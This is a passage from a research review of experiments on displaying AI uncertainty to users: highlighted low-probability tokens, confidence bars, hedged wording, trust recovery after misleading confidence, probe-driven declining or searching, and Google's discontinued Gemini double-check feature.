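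The displayed confidence was a fair guide in most rounds, but for two of the groups it was misleading in rounds 11 to 15. In those rounds, one group saw five wrong answers with a confidence of 70% to 100%, and the other saw five right answers with a confidence of 10% to 40%.

After the five confident errors, people bet an average of 5 cents and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a control group that saw no misleading rounds. The bets of people who saw the errors stayed low until the game ended 45 rounds later. Underconfident right answers lowered bets less than confident errors did, but reduced earnings nearly as much. Over those 45 rounds, the control group earned 5.2 cents a round, compared with 4.0 for the group that saw confident errors and 4.2 for the group that saw underconfident right answers.

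In a further test, three confident errors significantly lowered bets, but one did not. Misleading confidence on only the mathematics questions or only the trivia questions lowered bets by 0.9 cents on that kind of question and also by 0.5 cents on the other kind.

Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the size of a bet as a measure of trust in the AI. But people could also bet that the AI was wrong, so the bets reflect how well they thought they could read the confidence display. People who saw nine confident errors regained much of their skill at using the display, but not their confidence in it. They judged 72% of answers correctly up to round 40 and 84% afterwards, while their average bet rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents.

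Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a similar pattern with phrases instead of percentages. People played 50 rounds of a quiz about capital cities with an AI that introduced its answers with phrases such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure". They could use the AI's answer, which won a point if it was right and lost one if it was wrong, or look it up for no points. In the first 20 rounds, one group saw five right answers introduced with underconfident phrases, and another saw five wrong answers introduced with confident ones. Once the phrases were reliable again, the first group made 98% of their decisions correctly, doing as well as people who had never been misled, while the second made only 86% correctly.

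The groups had 25 people each, and Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude those who weren't trying. That may also have removed some of the people most confused by the phrases.

In their control experiment, which gave no feedback, people relied on answers that expressed neither certainty nor doubt ("The answer is…") about 90% of the time, as often as on answers that expressed certainty. If users read unflagged text in a product the same way, every error that a detector misses will look like a confident statement.

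These two games suggest that lost trust recovers slowly, if at all. Yet people adapt well when an AI's confidence is consistently too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people predicted over 50 rounds whether an AI was right, and saw the result after each round. With an overconfident AI, the accuracy of their predictions rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. With an underconfident AI, it rose from 62% to 88%. Both groups ended at about the same level as people whose AI was unbiased, who reached 86%.

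They describe this learning with a formula:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w · log-odds of stated confidence

Here b is a person's baseline trust and w is their sensitivity to the display. After each result, the model adjusts both in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. The model has the same form as Platt scaling, so people in effect learned to mentally recalibrate the score. At the start, they read a stated confidence of 50% as about a 65% chance of being right. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, they read it as about a 13% chance, according to the model.

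Many people failed to learn how to interpret the AI's confidence when Li and Steyvers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% never got above 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. A hallucination score labelled "72%" could cause the same problem if it is the risk of error and users read it as confidence.

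People can learn one rule to handle a constant bias, but a burst of confident errors breaks a rule that has just worked, and they can't know whether it will happen again. A product whose detector loses its calibration after a model update would be closer to the burst of errors. Li and Steyvers also made the signal far easier to learn from than any real one. Their score separated right from wrong answers with an AUC above 0.99, compared with about 0.90 for the best hallucination probes on long text.

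People in all these games also learned the truth within seconds, which seems essential. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI that showed no confidence display. Depending on the group, the AI argued for the right answer or the wrong one on the first four questions. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently helpful AI persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and Jones and colleagues found the two equally persuasive.

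Chat users seldom get such feedback, so they may keep trusting a bad display and may never learn how to read a good one. However, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites Han and Ko (2025) for the finding that obvious errors sharply reduce trust and later corrections partly restore it.

### Erring on the side of caution

Warren and colleagues infer from the asymmetry they found that displays should lean towards caution. Zhou and colleagues' result supports this, since people recovered fully from the AI's underconfidence. But underconfidence did more harm in the early rounds, when people made the right decision 66% of the time with the underconfident AI and 76% with the overconfident one.

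The inference also leaves out how often each mistake would occur. Warren and colleagues used as many wrong answers as right ones, but in most products right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones, so added caution falls mainly on right answers. In the earlier example of 100 statements, lowering the detector's threshold caught 4 more errors but raised 16 more false alarms. In the betting game, five underconfident right answers reduced later earnings by 1.0 cent a round, and five confident errors reduced them by 1.2 cents. If false flags did comparable harm, the four added for each extra error caught would do far more harm than catching that error prevented.

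This comparison counts only the effect on later decisions. Where a missed error is expensive, its direct harm can still justify a lower threshold.

Understating the language model's confidence everywhere is a poor strategy. Users who get feedback will learn to correct for it. In Li and Steyvers' model, people who had spent 50 rounds with an underconfident AI read a stated 50% as about a 92% chance of being right. Users who get no feedback will believe the stated figure and waste time checking sound answers.

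## What uncertainty displays do to users' decisions

A test of the fifth premise has to record which answers people accept, what they check and how often they end up right. An uncertainty display can lead people to reject more of a model's wrong answers, accept more of its right ones, or do better at one and worse at the other. Overall accuracy combines these effects, so the test also needs to report the share of wrong answers people reject separately from the share of right answers they accept.

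Villavicencio and colleagues tested three displays on the same answers. They recruited 192 Americans online, asked for a degree and excluded anyone who worked in medicine. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. For every question they saw an answer that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, and they could open its links or search the web before deciding. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One group of 48 saw plain answers, and three more groups of 48 each saw one of these displays:

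- red shading on single words, darker where the logprob was lower
- a red bar that showed one percentage for the whole answer, which the model gave when asked how uncertain it was
- a diagram of the reasoning, with a central claim, arguments for and against it, and a percentage for each, which also came from asking the model

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final answers right | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
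|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 83% | 52% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Red words | 73% | 89% | 57% | 65% | 4.16 |
| Bar for the whole answer | 66% | 77% | 55% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Diagram of steps | 67% | 82% | 52% | 65% | 3.96 |

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Compared with plain answers, the red words significantly raised agreement with the AI, and the bar and the diagram significantly lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

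### Highlighted words

The red words raised agreement about equally for right and wrong answers, so accuracy did not change. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people accepted more errors despite the warning because cues on single words reassure them. This is plausible because most words in a fluent answer have high token probabilities and stay unshaded, and many of the low probabilities fall on harmless choices of phrasing. A reader who looks at the few red words and finds nothing wrong may conclude that the rest is sound. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others found it distracting.

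The rise in agreement barely reached statistical significance, and the study tested about a dozen outcomes, so the rise could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that the shading didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) found that highlighting tokens with low logprobs made people more cautious in an experiment with 400 participants. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, with a small bonus for good answers. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. One group saw tokens with a probability below 0.37 in red and those between 0.37 and 0.61 in pink. A second group saw plain advice followed by a request to verify it. A third saw advice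 that argued for an answer without stating it.

The most informative cases are those in which the advice contradicted a person's first answer. On the logic questions, people then behaved as follows:

| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With highlighted words | 52% | 62% |
| With a request to verify it | 71% | 56% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 63% |

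People who saw the highlights rejected wrong advice significantly more often. They also followed right advice less often, and although that drop wasn't significant, it was nearly as large, so the highlights probably made people warier of all advice. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. The researchers had GPT-4o produce both right and wrong advice for each question, and a model can argue for a wrong option in predictable words, so the highlights were also unlikely to mark the errors.

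In the jar task, the highlights made people less willing to adopt the AI's number outright. When the advice was better than their first guess, 30% of people with highlights adopted it completely, compared with 47% of those with plain advice. But 80% of each group moved at least halfway towards it. People with highlights also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. On the logic questions, the confidence of people with highlights rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

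The fixed sentence did better than the highlights, which counts against replacing standing notices with flags. It was the only version that significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice (p = 0.04), but it had no such effect on the jars. Each person also saw only four pieces of advice, so the experiment can't show whether the sentence would still work after people had seen it many times.

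In an older experiment, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared two signals for choosing which code to highlight. They gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short Python problems, each with a faulty solution by Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI has long since replaced. Each programmer repaired one solution without highlights, one with highlights on tokens that had a probability below 0.69, and one with highlights on tokens that at least four of six other programmers had changed when repairing the same code. Across the three problems, the two kinds of highlights covered almost the same number of characters.

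| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens that others had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken (limit 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens that people changed | – | 26% | 65% |

The low-probability highlights were no more helpful than no highlights. They often fell on words such as "class", "if" and "return", which were correct but could easily have been something else. In one solution, the main fault was an extra "0" at the end of every output. The edit-based highlight marked that character, while the low-probability highlights marked correct parts of the code. Programmers finished significantly faster with edit-based highlights than with low-probability ones, but the difference in tests passed wasn't significant, which is unsurprising with 30 people.

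The edit-based signal was close to an answer key because it came from people who had already fixed the same programs. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a company could train a general version on records of programmers' edits. Such a model would make mistakes that theirs couldn't, so their result is an upper limit on what this kind of highlight can do. Even so, deleting the marked "0" made the program pass every test but left it failing in one rare case that neither the tests nor the highlight covered.

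The biggest improvement came with an even older model, GPT-3. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had 120 people use a search tool built on GPT-3 to decide which car in each pair had more cargo space for its length. One group saw plain text. A second saw measurements with a probability of 50% or less in red, and a third saw the same red, with all other measurements in green. All groups did well on the first two choices, which were easy. On the third choice, the tool's first reply often gave a cargo space that was far too small. The right car was chosen by 26% of people who saw plain text, 53% of those who saw red, and 58% of those who saw red and green.

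People improved because they asked follow-up questions. Among those who had asked for the whole comparison in one query, 15 of 31 with colours asked a useful follow-up question on the hard choice, compared with 2 of 19 with plain text. The colours prompted few needless checks on the easy choice before it, where 5 of 24 people with colours asked again, compared with 2 of 19 with plain text.

Spatharioti and colleagues designed the task so that the colours could point users to errors. They gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the hard choice, so errors tended to come with low probabilities and a repeated question returned the right numbers. The result shows how people respond to a good signal when a check takes seconds, and about half of them still didn't follow up.

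Accurate highlights don't guarantee good decisions. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 employees of their company biographies written by an early version of ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong. The highlights were based on human checkers' labels for every fact, so they had in effect no misses or false alarms. After each of four biographies, participants judged whether one statement about the subject was correct, and they could open the Wikipedia article to check. Those who saw no highlights were right 78% of the time, compared with 66% for those who saw the wrong facts highlighted in orange. The difference wasn't significant, as each of these groups had fewer than 30 people, but highlights that mark every error should have brought the figure close to 100%.

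This may be because people treated the orange highlights as a substitute for checking. They opened Wikipedia for 37% of the biographies, compared with 58% in the group without highlights, although this difference wasn't significant either. Some may also have mistaken the colour for emphasis, as in a textbook. A group that saw the correct facts in blue did no better than the group without highlights.

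People judged more statements correctly when they never saw the wrong facts. They got 86% right when "[..]" replaced those facts and 90% right when vaguer wording did, both significantly better than with orange highlights. These groups could use a simple rule, that any statement whose details were missing from the text was false. Readers with orange highlights could use an equally simple rule, but many evidently didn't.

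Highlights can raise users' trust in a system even when much of its answer is wrong. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 104 employees of a technology company rated six ways of marking how factual each part of an answer was. The researchers wrote the answer, which was about Beyoncé's films, and its scores by hand, and made about half of the answer wrong. All six designs raised trust in the system, from 2.6 out of 7 to between 3.2 and 3.6. Trust rose among people who had noticed that the answer was poor and fell among the 17 who had thought it accurate. The researchers took this as a sign that the designs helped people calibrate their trust, but people who start with extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle on a second rating anyway.

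The favourite design coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green. It was again the favourite in *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments with 208 participants. Neither paper measured decisions. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large randomised experiment that includes uncertainty highlighting, also measured trust as its outcome.

### A score for the whole answer

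The bar in the medical experiment made people less sure of their own answers but did not improve those answers. People who saw it accepted fewer right answers than the group without a display (77% against 83%) and slightly more wrong ones (55% against 52%). Both differences are in the wrong direction, though they are small enough to be chance.

Weak evidence suggests that the bar helped people decide when to search. Those who saw it reported doing their own web search on 53% of the questions the AI got wrong and 38% of those it got right, a significant difference. The group with no display also reported searching more often when the AI was wrong, 57% against 48%, so other clues, such as broken links, may have prompted some of the searches.

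Percentages did influence decisions in the city-photograph experiment by Li and colleagues, but each percentage applied to a single guess. A medical answer contains many claims, and a bar at 50% doesn't show which ones to look up. Villavicencio and colleagues also left the model's stated scores uncalibrated to imitate current products. Some participants noticed that the level of certainty didn't always match the quality of the answer, and said this made them less willing to use it.

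### Marked reasoning steps

People who saw the diagram of steps checked the AI's answers less often than people who saw no display. They opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. More of them also said they had based their final answer on the AI's (74%, compared with 68%). Twelve of them said they hadn't verified the answers, compared with five people who saw the bar and four who saw red words.

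Villavicencio and colleagues think that people treated the diagram itself as a check. Since accuracy hardly changed, either the checks they skipped wouldn't have helped or the diagram made up for them, and the experiment can't show which. If the skipped checks wouldn't have helped, the diagram did no harm here, though it didn't save a significant amount of time. On questions where a link does contain the answer, a display that cuts link visits by 40% could do real harm.

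Highlights that show a model's evidence may carry a similar risk. *HoT* (2025) describes a method that makes a model highlight the facts in a question that it uses in its reasoning, and warns that the highlights may fool users into accepting wrong answers. To reduce this risk, it has a second model rate each highlight so that a product could fade the doubtful ones. In a test, the second model gave its highest rating to 79% of the highlights in right answers and 73% of those in wrong ones, so most highlights in wrong answers would still appear in the strongest colour.

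The medical experiment can't show whether the level of detail caused the different results for words, steps and whole answers. The word scores came from logprobs and the other two from asking the model, and only the step scores were then calibrated. The displays also differed in form (shading, a bar and a diagram), and the diagram included arguments for and against each claim, which may affect decisions even without percentages. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail has its own usual method and that using one method for all three would produce unnatural displays, which is a fair reason to compare three realistic designs. To isolate the effect of detail, an experiment would have to take one signal, average it over words, steps or the whole answer, and show it in the same colour each time.

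### Hedged wording

A product can also express doubt in the wording of an answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this on 404 people, again with eight yes-or-no medical questions and an AI that was wrong on half of them. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. For two groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No". One group read first-person hedges like "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other read impersonal ones like "It's not clear, but it seems". A third group saw no hedges, and a fourth had no AI. Everyone could search the web.

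The paper gives agreement and accuracy for each group. Because half of the AI's answers were right, these two numbers also give a rough estimate of how many right and wrong answers people accepted. Let R be the share of right answers they accepted and W the share of wrong ones. Then

agreement = (R + W) / 2

accuracy = (R + 1 − W) / 2

Adding and subtracting gives R = agreement + accuracy − 0.5 and W = agreement − accuracy + 0.5. The results are approximate because the published percentages come from a statistical model and aren't simple averages.

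| Version | Agreed with the AI | Final answers right | Accepted right answers (estimate) | Accepted wrong answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 81% | 64% | 95% | 67% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 75% | 73% | 98% | 52% |
| "It's not clear, but…" | 78% | 68% | 96% | 60% |
| No AI | – | 74% | – | – |

First-person hedges significantly lowered users' agreement with the model and raised their accuracy. By the estimate, users accepted fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones, which is what a warning should achieve. The paper's own analysis also attributes the gain in accuracy to users accepting fewer wrong answers.

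Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, however, so a right answer was as likely to have one as a wrong answer. In the first-person group, accuracy was about the same with a hedge (76%) as without one (74%), and both were well above the 64% in the group that never saw a hedge. The hedges seem to have made people more careful in general. This helped because the AI was wrong half the time, while people who searched for themselves were right 74% of the time. Even with the best version of the AI's answers, people did no better than those without AI.

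Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters, because the effects of impersonal hedges were not significant and were weaker than those of first-person hedges. But a direct comparison of the two found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. They differed more clearly in whether people wanted to use the system, a rating that fell from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges but didn't fall with impersonal ones. A company might therefore prefer impersonal hedges, even though their effect on users' accuracy was weaker.

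Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence on wording. They measured how often people relied on an answer after each of dozens of opening phrases, including these:

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
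| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The figures for "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" differ by 28 percentage points, though the phrases mean nearly the same thing. Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 people per phrase. Part of that gap may therefore be chance, but chance can't explain the full range from 4% to 96%.

In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, almost nobody relied on an answer that began with "I'm not sure", while people in the medical experiment still agreed with about three quarters of the hedged answers. Much of this difference comes from the choices people had. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, they could decline the AI's answer and look it up instead. In the medical experiment, they had to finish with yes or no, and even people who never saw the AI's answers matched 58% of them. If a model began with "I'm not sure" whenever it was slightly uncertain, users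 with an easy alternative would discard many right answers. Zhou and colleagues also found that "I'm not sure" is among the hedges chat models write most often.

### Why the results conflict

Highlights based on token probabilities raised agreement in one experiment and lowered it in another. They made no difference to programmers but doubled accuracy among people choosing cars. Signal quality explains part of this variation. For the programmers, accurate highlights worked better than inaccurate ones of about the same size, and in the car task the low probabilities coincided with the errors. But signal quality can't explain all of it, because random hedges improved decisions and error-free orange highlights didn't.

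Whether users have a good way to check seems to matter more. In the car task they only had to ask again, and the programmers could run their code against the tests. In the hedging experiment, a web search usually led to the right answer. The people who answered logic questions had nothing to consult, so those who distrusted the advice could only keep their own answer, and participants' first answers were right just 36% of the time. Even a very accurate flag can't help much in that situation.

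Difficulty has a similar effect when people can check answers but do it badly. One participant in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues reported checking the answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of the questions right. However, the questions came from the same collection that Kim and colleagues used, so difficulty probably doesn't explain why hedges helped in one study and none of the three displays helped in the other.

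A better explanation is that the later participants were already wary. Without any display, they accepted 52% of the AI's wrong answers, about the same share that people in the 2023 experiment accepted after first-person hedges, so a display had less overreliance to reduce. Without a display, they also rejected more right answers than the 2023 participants did (17% compared with roughly 5%), and a warning doesn't correct that error. Several said they checked answers because earlier chatbots had misled them. The second study also used a different pool of people and put a search panel beside every question, so the change may not reflect a wider shift in how people treat AI.

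Prominence may matter too. A hedge that replaces "Yes" at the start of an answer is hard to overlook and needs no explanation. When words are shown in red, users have to remember what red means and then decide whether it matters that the model gave a word like "typically" a low probability. Most of the displays that didn't improve accuracy required this kind of interpretation.

None of these seven experiments showed people a score from a hidden-state probe. Four used token probabilities, and one of those also tested two other displays. Do and Geyer used human labels, Kim and colleagues assigned hedges at random, and Zhou and colleagues wrote their phrases in advance. A probe trained on names and dates would mark harmless phrasing much less often than token probabilities do, so its highlights should be easier to use, but that is an inference from detection accuracy. All seven experiments used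 set tasks instead of people's own questions, and only the programmers worked on problems from their own profession.

### When most answers are right

In the two medical experiments and on the logic questions, half of the AI's answers were wrong. Researchers choose this split so that agreeing every time is no better than guessing and there are enough errors to measure. In a product, most answers are right, so the same user behaviour can have a very different result.

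The red words in the medical experiment raised the acceptance of right answers by 5.9 percentage points and of wrong ones by 5.6. If half of the answers are right, the effect on accuracy is 0.5 × 5.9 − 0.5 × 5.6, or about zero. If 90% are right, it is 0.9 × 5.9 − 0.1 × 5.6, or nearly 5 points. The same calculation for the other displays gives:

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Change in right decisions, AI right 50% of the time | Change in right decisions, AI right 90% of the time |
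|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red words, Villavicencio and colleagues | 83% → 89% | 52% → 57% | 0 | +5 |
| Bar, Villavicencio and colleagues | 83% → 77% | 52% → 55% | −5 | −6 |
| Diagram, Villavicencio and colleagues | 83% → 82% | 52% → 52% | 0 | −1 |
| Highlighted words, Bo and colleagues | 66% → 52% | 56% → 38% | +2 | −11 |
| Request to verify, Bo and colleagues | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | +9 | +6 |
| First-person hedge, Kim and colleagues | 95% → 98% | 67% → 52% | +9 | +4 |

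The highlights on the logic questions go from slightly helpful to harmful once more than 56% of the advice that contradicts the user is right. Beyond that point, they lead to more wrong decisions than right ones. The red words go from harmful to helpful, but they still aren't a good warning. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people who saw red words would get 84% of the questions right, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer.

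Many of the differences behind this table aren't statistically significant, and the result for hedges depends on a small rise in how often people accepted right answers, which may be due to chance. The calculation also assumes that people would treat a better AI just as they treated a poor one, although regular users would probably learn to accept more of its answers. It counts every mistake equally, which would be wrong for questions about drug doses, for example.

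## Showing the signal, acting on it, or keeping it inside the system

Showing users a model's uncertainty improved their decisions in only a few experiments, but developers don't have to display a useful uncertainty score. The software can use it internally to determine what to do next.

### Five uses for one score

Suppose a model drafts a sentence about when a company launched a drug, and a probe puts the chance that the year is wrong at 40%. The product could respond in five ways:

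| Response | What the user gets | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Show a flag | The year, underlined | Time to check it, and some attention to later flags |
| Decline to answer | "I don't know" | A right answer |
| Search the web and rewrite | A year with a link, some seconds later | The wait and the compute |
| Hedge the wording | "I'm not sure, but it may have been 2014" | A right answer, if the user discards it |
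| Ask a human reviewer | A checked year, minutes or hours later | The reviewer's time and the wait |

Each response needs its own threshold, set by the same rule as for flags, because a false alarm does a different amount of harm in each case. If catching one error justifies 20 needless searches but only two lost answers, the product should search when the risk is above about 5% and decline only when it is above 33%.

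A product can also combine responses by searching first, rewriting the sentence, scoring it again, and flagging only what is still doubtful. The builder would have to calibrate the second score separately, because text based on retrieved pages differs from text the model writes from memory.

When scores are used to choose answers for human review, they only have to be in roughly the right order and don't have to be calibrated. A team that can check 50 answers out of 1,000 takes the 50 with the highest scores.

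The reviewer can also be a larger model. To detect requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues accepted a probe's classification when its score was very high or very low, and sent the remaining cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error on the test data than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

Training a probe may also make the model hedge more, without a separate step. Obeso and colleagues noticed that some of their LoRA probes, trained with little restriction on how far the adapters could change the model, made the model more likely to admit uncertainty instead of inventing an answer. They call this anecdotal, and adapters with no restriction also made the model's answers worse overall.

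### The argument that display is redundant

If a score is good enough to show, it may be good enough to act on, and then nobody needs to see it. The argument runs like this:

1. A flag helps only if it changes what the user does, for example by prompting a search or leading the user to drop a claim.
2. If the user knows nothing relevant beyond the score, the best response depends only on the score and on what errors and checks cost.
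3. Software that has the score and knows those costs can make the same response itself.
4. Software would make it every time, while users overlook some flags and misread others.

Step 4 has good support. In the experiment on choosing cars, about half of the people who needed to ask again didn't, even with coloured measurements. Software could have repeated every doubtful query automatically. Do and Geyer's participants also judged fewer statements correctly when the wrong facts were highlighted than when they were missing or vaguer.

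But their labels were effectively free of mistakes, and a real detector would also remove true facts. Suppose an answer contains 50 names and dates, 5 of them made up. With the earlier detector, which has 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate, deleting everything flagged would remove on average 3.5 fabrications and 4.5 true details, which many readers would accept. If only one detail is made up, the software would delete an average of seven true details for every false one. The reader couldn't tell what was missing, whereas highlighting the flagged details would leave the true ones on the page.

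### What the user can add

Step 2 fails whenever the user knows something that the system doesn't. Suppose a historian asks for a summary of her own period, recognises 80% of the real names in it, and never mistakes an invented name for a real one. The answer with 5 fabrications has eight flags on average, and she can dismiss 3.6 of the 4.5 false ones without checking them. That leaves 3.5 true flags and 0.9 false ones, so the flags she checks have a precision of 80%, compared with 44% for software acting alone on all eight.

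This advantage is smaller for users who know less about the subject. A patient reading about an unfamiliar drug cannot tell which flagged claims are true, so the flags are no more precise for the patient than for the software. Users who share a misconception with the model will also dismiss a correct flag on it.

Step 3 can also fail, because the user knows what the text is for and how serious an error would be, while the software often has to infer both.

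Checks that are easy for a user are often easy for software too, such as running a program's tests, repeating a query or opening a link. This weakens the argument, sometimes made for flags, that users can easily check what is flagged. Showing a flag has a clear advantage only when the software can't access the evidence, such as the label on a medicine bottle, a paper contract or what somebody agreed to in yesterday's meeting. In the medicine example, flagging one doubtful dose saves the user from comparing the whole answer with the label.

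### Declining to answer

The most drastic response is to stop the answer. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI chose to be hard for models. A LoRA probe scored every token as the model wrote it. If any token scored above a threshold, the software stopped the answer and replaced it with a reply such as "I don't know". At a threshold of 0.5, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 19.1% of the questions instead of 76.1%, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%.

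Multiplying the share of questions attempted by the accuracy shows what users would gain and lose. Per 1,000 questions, the results for the five models were:

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share of right answers lost | Share of wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 → 11 | 81 → 11 | 46% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 212 → 96 | 549 → 95 | 55% | 83% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 55 → 29 | 240 → 47 | 48% | 80% |
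| Gemma 2 9B | 54 → 21 | 544 → 71 | 61% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44 → 13 | 750 → 99 | 71% | 87% |

Obeso and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucinations meaningfully currently requires giving up about half of the correct answers. They call this impractical for products whose users expect both accuracy and helpfulness.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the software stopped 570 answers, of which 454 were wrong and 116 were right. Stopping the same number at random would have removed about 411 wrong answers and 159 right ones, so the probe was only slightly better than chance. It had 83% recall at a 55% false positive rate, whereas the LoRA probe for the same model caught 95% of errors on trivia at a 10% false positive rate. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap, because the trivia test left out borderline questions and SimpleQA likely contains many facts that a model has only partly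 learned. A higher threshold would have kept more right answers but let more wrong ones through.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer counts as a gain of 1, a wrong answer as a loss of c, and "I don't know" as 0, then stopping the 570 answers (454 wrong, 116 right) helps when 454 × c is greater than 116, or c is above about 0.26. On this test, declining to give those answers is better even if a wrong answer does only a third as much harm as a right answer does good.

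But declining, like flagging, gets harder to justify as models improve. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right and the probe's recall and false positive rate stay the same. The software then withholds about 492 right answers to avoid 83 wrong ones, and c has to be about 6 before declining is worthwhile. Some questions about medicine or law would reach that threshold, but most everyday questions wouldn't.

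A flag at the same threshold would have kept the 116 correct answers on the screen. But it would also have marked 570 of Llama's 761 answers, and a warning on three out of four answers is hardly different from a warning on every answer.

Searching the web looks better than either. The search would have to answer only 116 of the 570 stopped questions correctly, about one in five, to make up for every right answer lost. It would also have to avoid adding new errors, and it takes longer, but the software would run it only on the doubtful questions.

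Stopping at the first doubtful token can't work on long answers. At a 10% false positive rate, the software would cut off nearly every correct answer containing 50 names and dates. Users would also see an answer appear and then vanish. For long text, a builder would have to drop or rewrite individual sentences instead.

### Gemini's double-check

For a few years, Google offered something that looked much like a hallucination flag. It added a double-check button in September 2023 to Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, and extended it to most supported languages in February 2024, according to Google's *Release Notes* (2026). When a user clicked the button under a finished answer, the software searched the web and coloured the statements in the answer. A 2024 help page from Google gives the meaning of each colour:

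- Green meant that the search had found content likely to be similar to the statement.
- Orange meant that the search had found content likely to be different, or nothing relevant at all.
- Statements without colour either didn't express facts or couldn't be evaluated for lack of information.

So the colours were based on comparing the text with search results, not on the model's probabilities or hidden states. This can catch some confident errors, because a web page can contradict a statement however sure the model was of it. But a misconception that many websites repeat could be marked green. Orange could mark either a date that reliable sources contradict, which deserves suspicion, or a true detail about an obscure person that no page mentions. Users could tell these cases apart only by clicking on the statement to see what the search had found.

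Green statements came with a link, but Google warned that Gemini hadn't necessarily used the linked page to write the answer. The check skipped code, tables, and answers that drew on connected apps.

Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, part of a design guide, cites the feature as a good way to express uncertainty visually. It praises Gemini for explaining the steps of the check while users wait. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and that designers should test them with the product's actual users. The experiments on highlighting support this warning.

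Users had to ask for the check, so it didn't bother anyone with unrequested false alarms. But people who already believe an answer have little reason to click, and they most need a warning.

The feature then disappeared from Google's documentation. A Google safety page still described it in May 2025. By late May 2026, the index of Google's help centre still had a section with "Double-check" in its title, but the article listed there was about related sources. In October 2026 that article, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, described only source links, with no coloured statements. The documentation therefore changed between May 2025 and May 2026, though the button may have been removed at a different time. Google did not announce or explain a removal in its release notes up to the end of July 2026.

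Links to sources may have replaced a second search after the answer. Bard could already show which part of an answer matched a source in May 2023, and Gemini added links at the ends of paragraphs in July 2024. In April 2025, Google began replacing the list of sources under each answer with a button, as Android Authority's *Gemini could clean up how it shares sources, similar to ChatGPT* (2025) reported. If a model searches the web before it answers, searching again afterwards will often find the same pages. Low use or the cost of the extra searches could equally explain the change.

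Google has continued in this direction. Diaz (2026), in *Only the facts*, reports that in October Google was making links more prominent in its search engine's AI answers so that users could check facts. Prominent links suit the people who told Warren and colleagues that they check answers by searching and opening sources. But a link under a false claim can make the claim look better supported than it is, and users discover this only if they read the linked page.

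### What other products show

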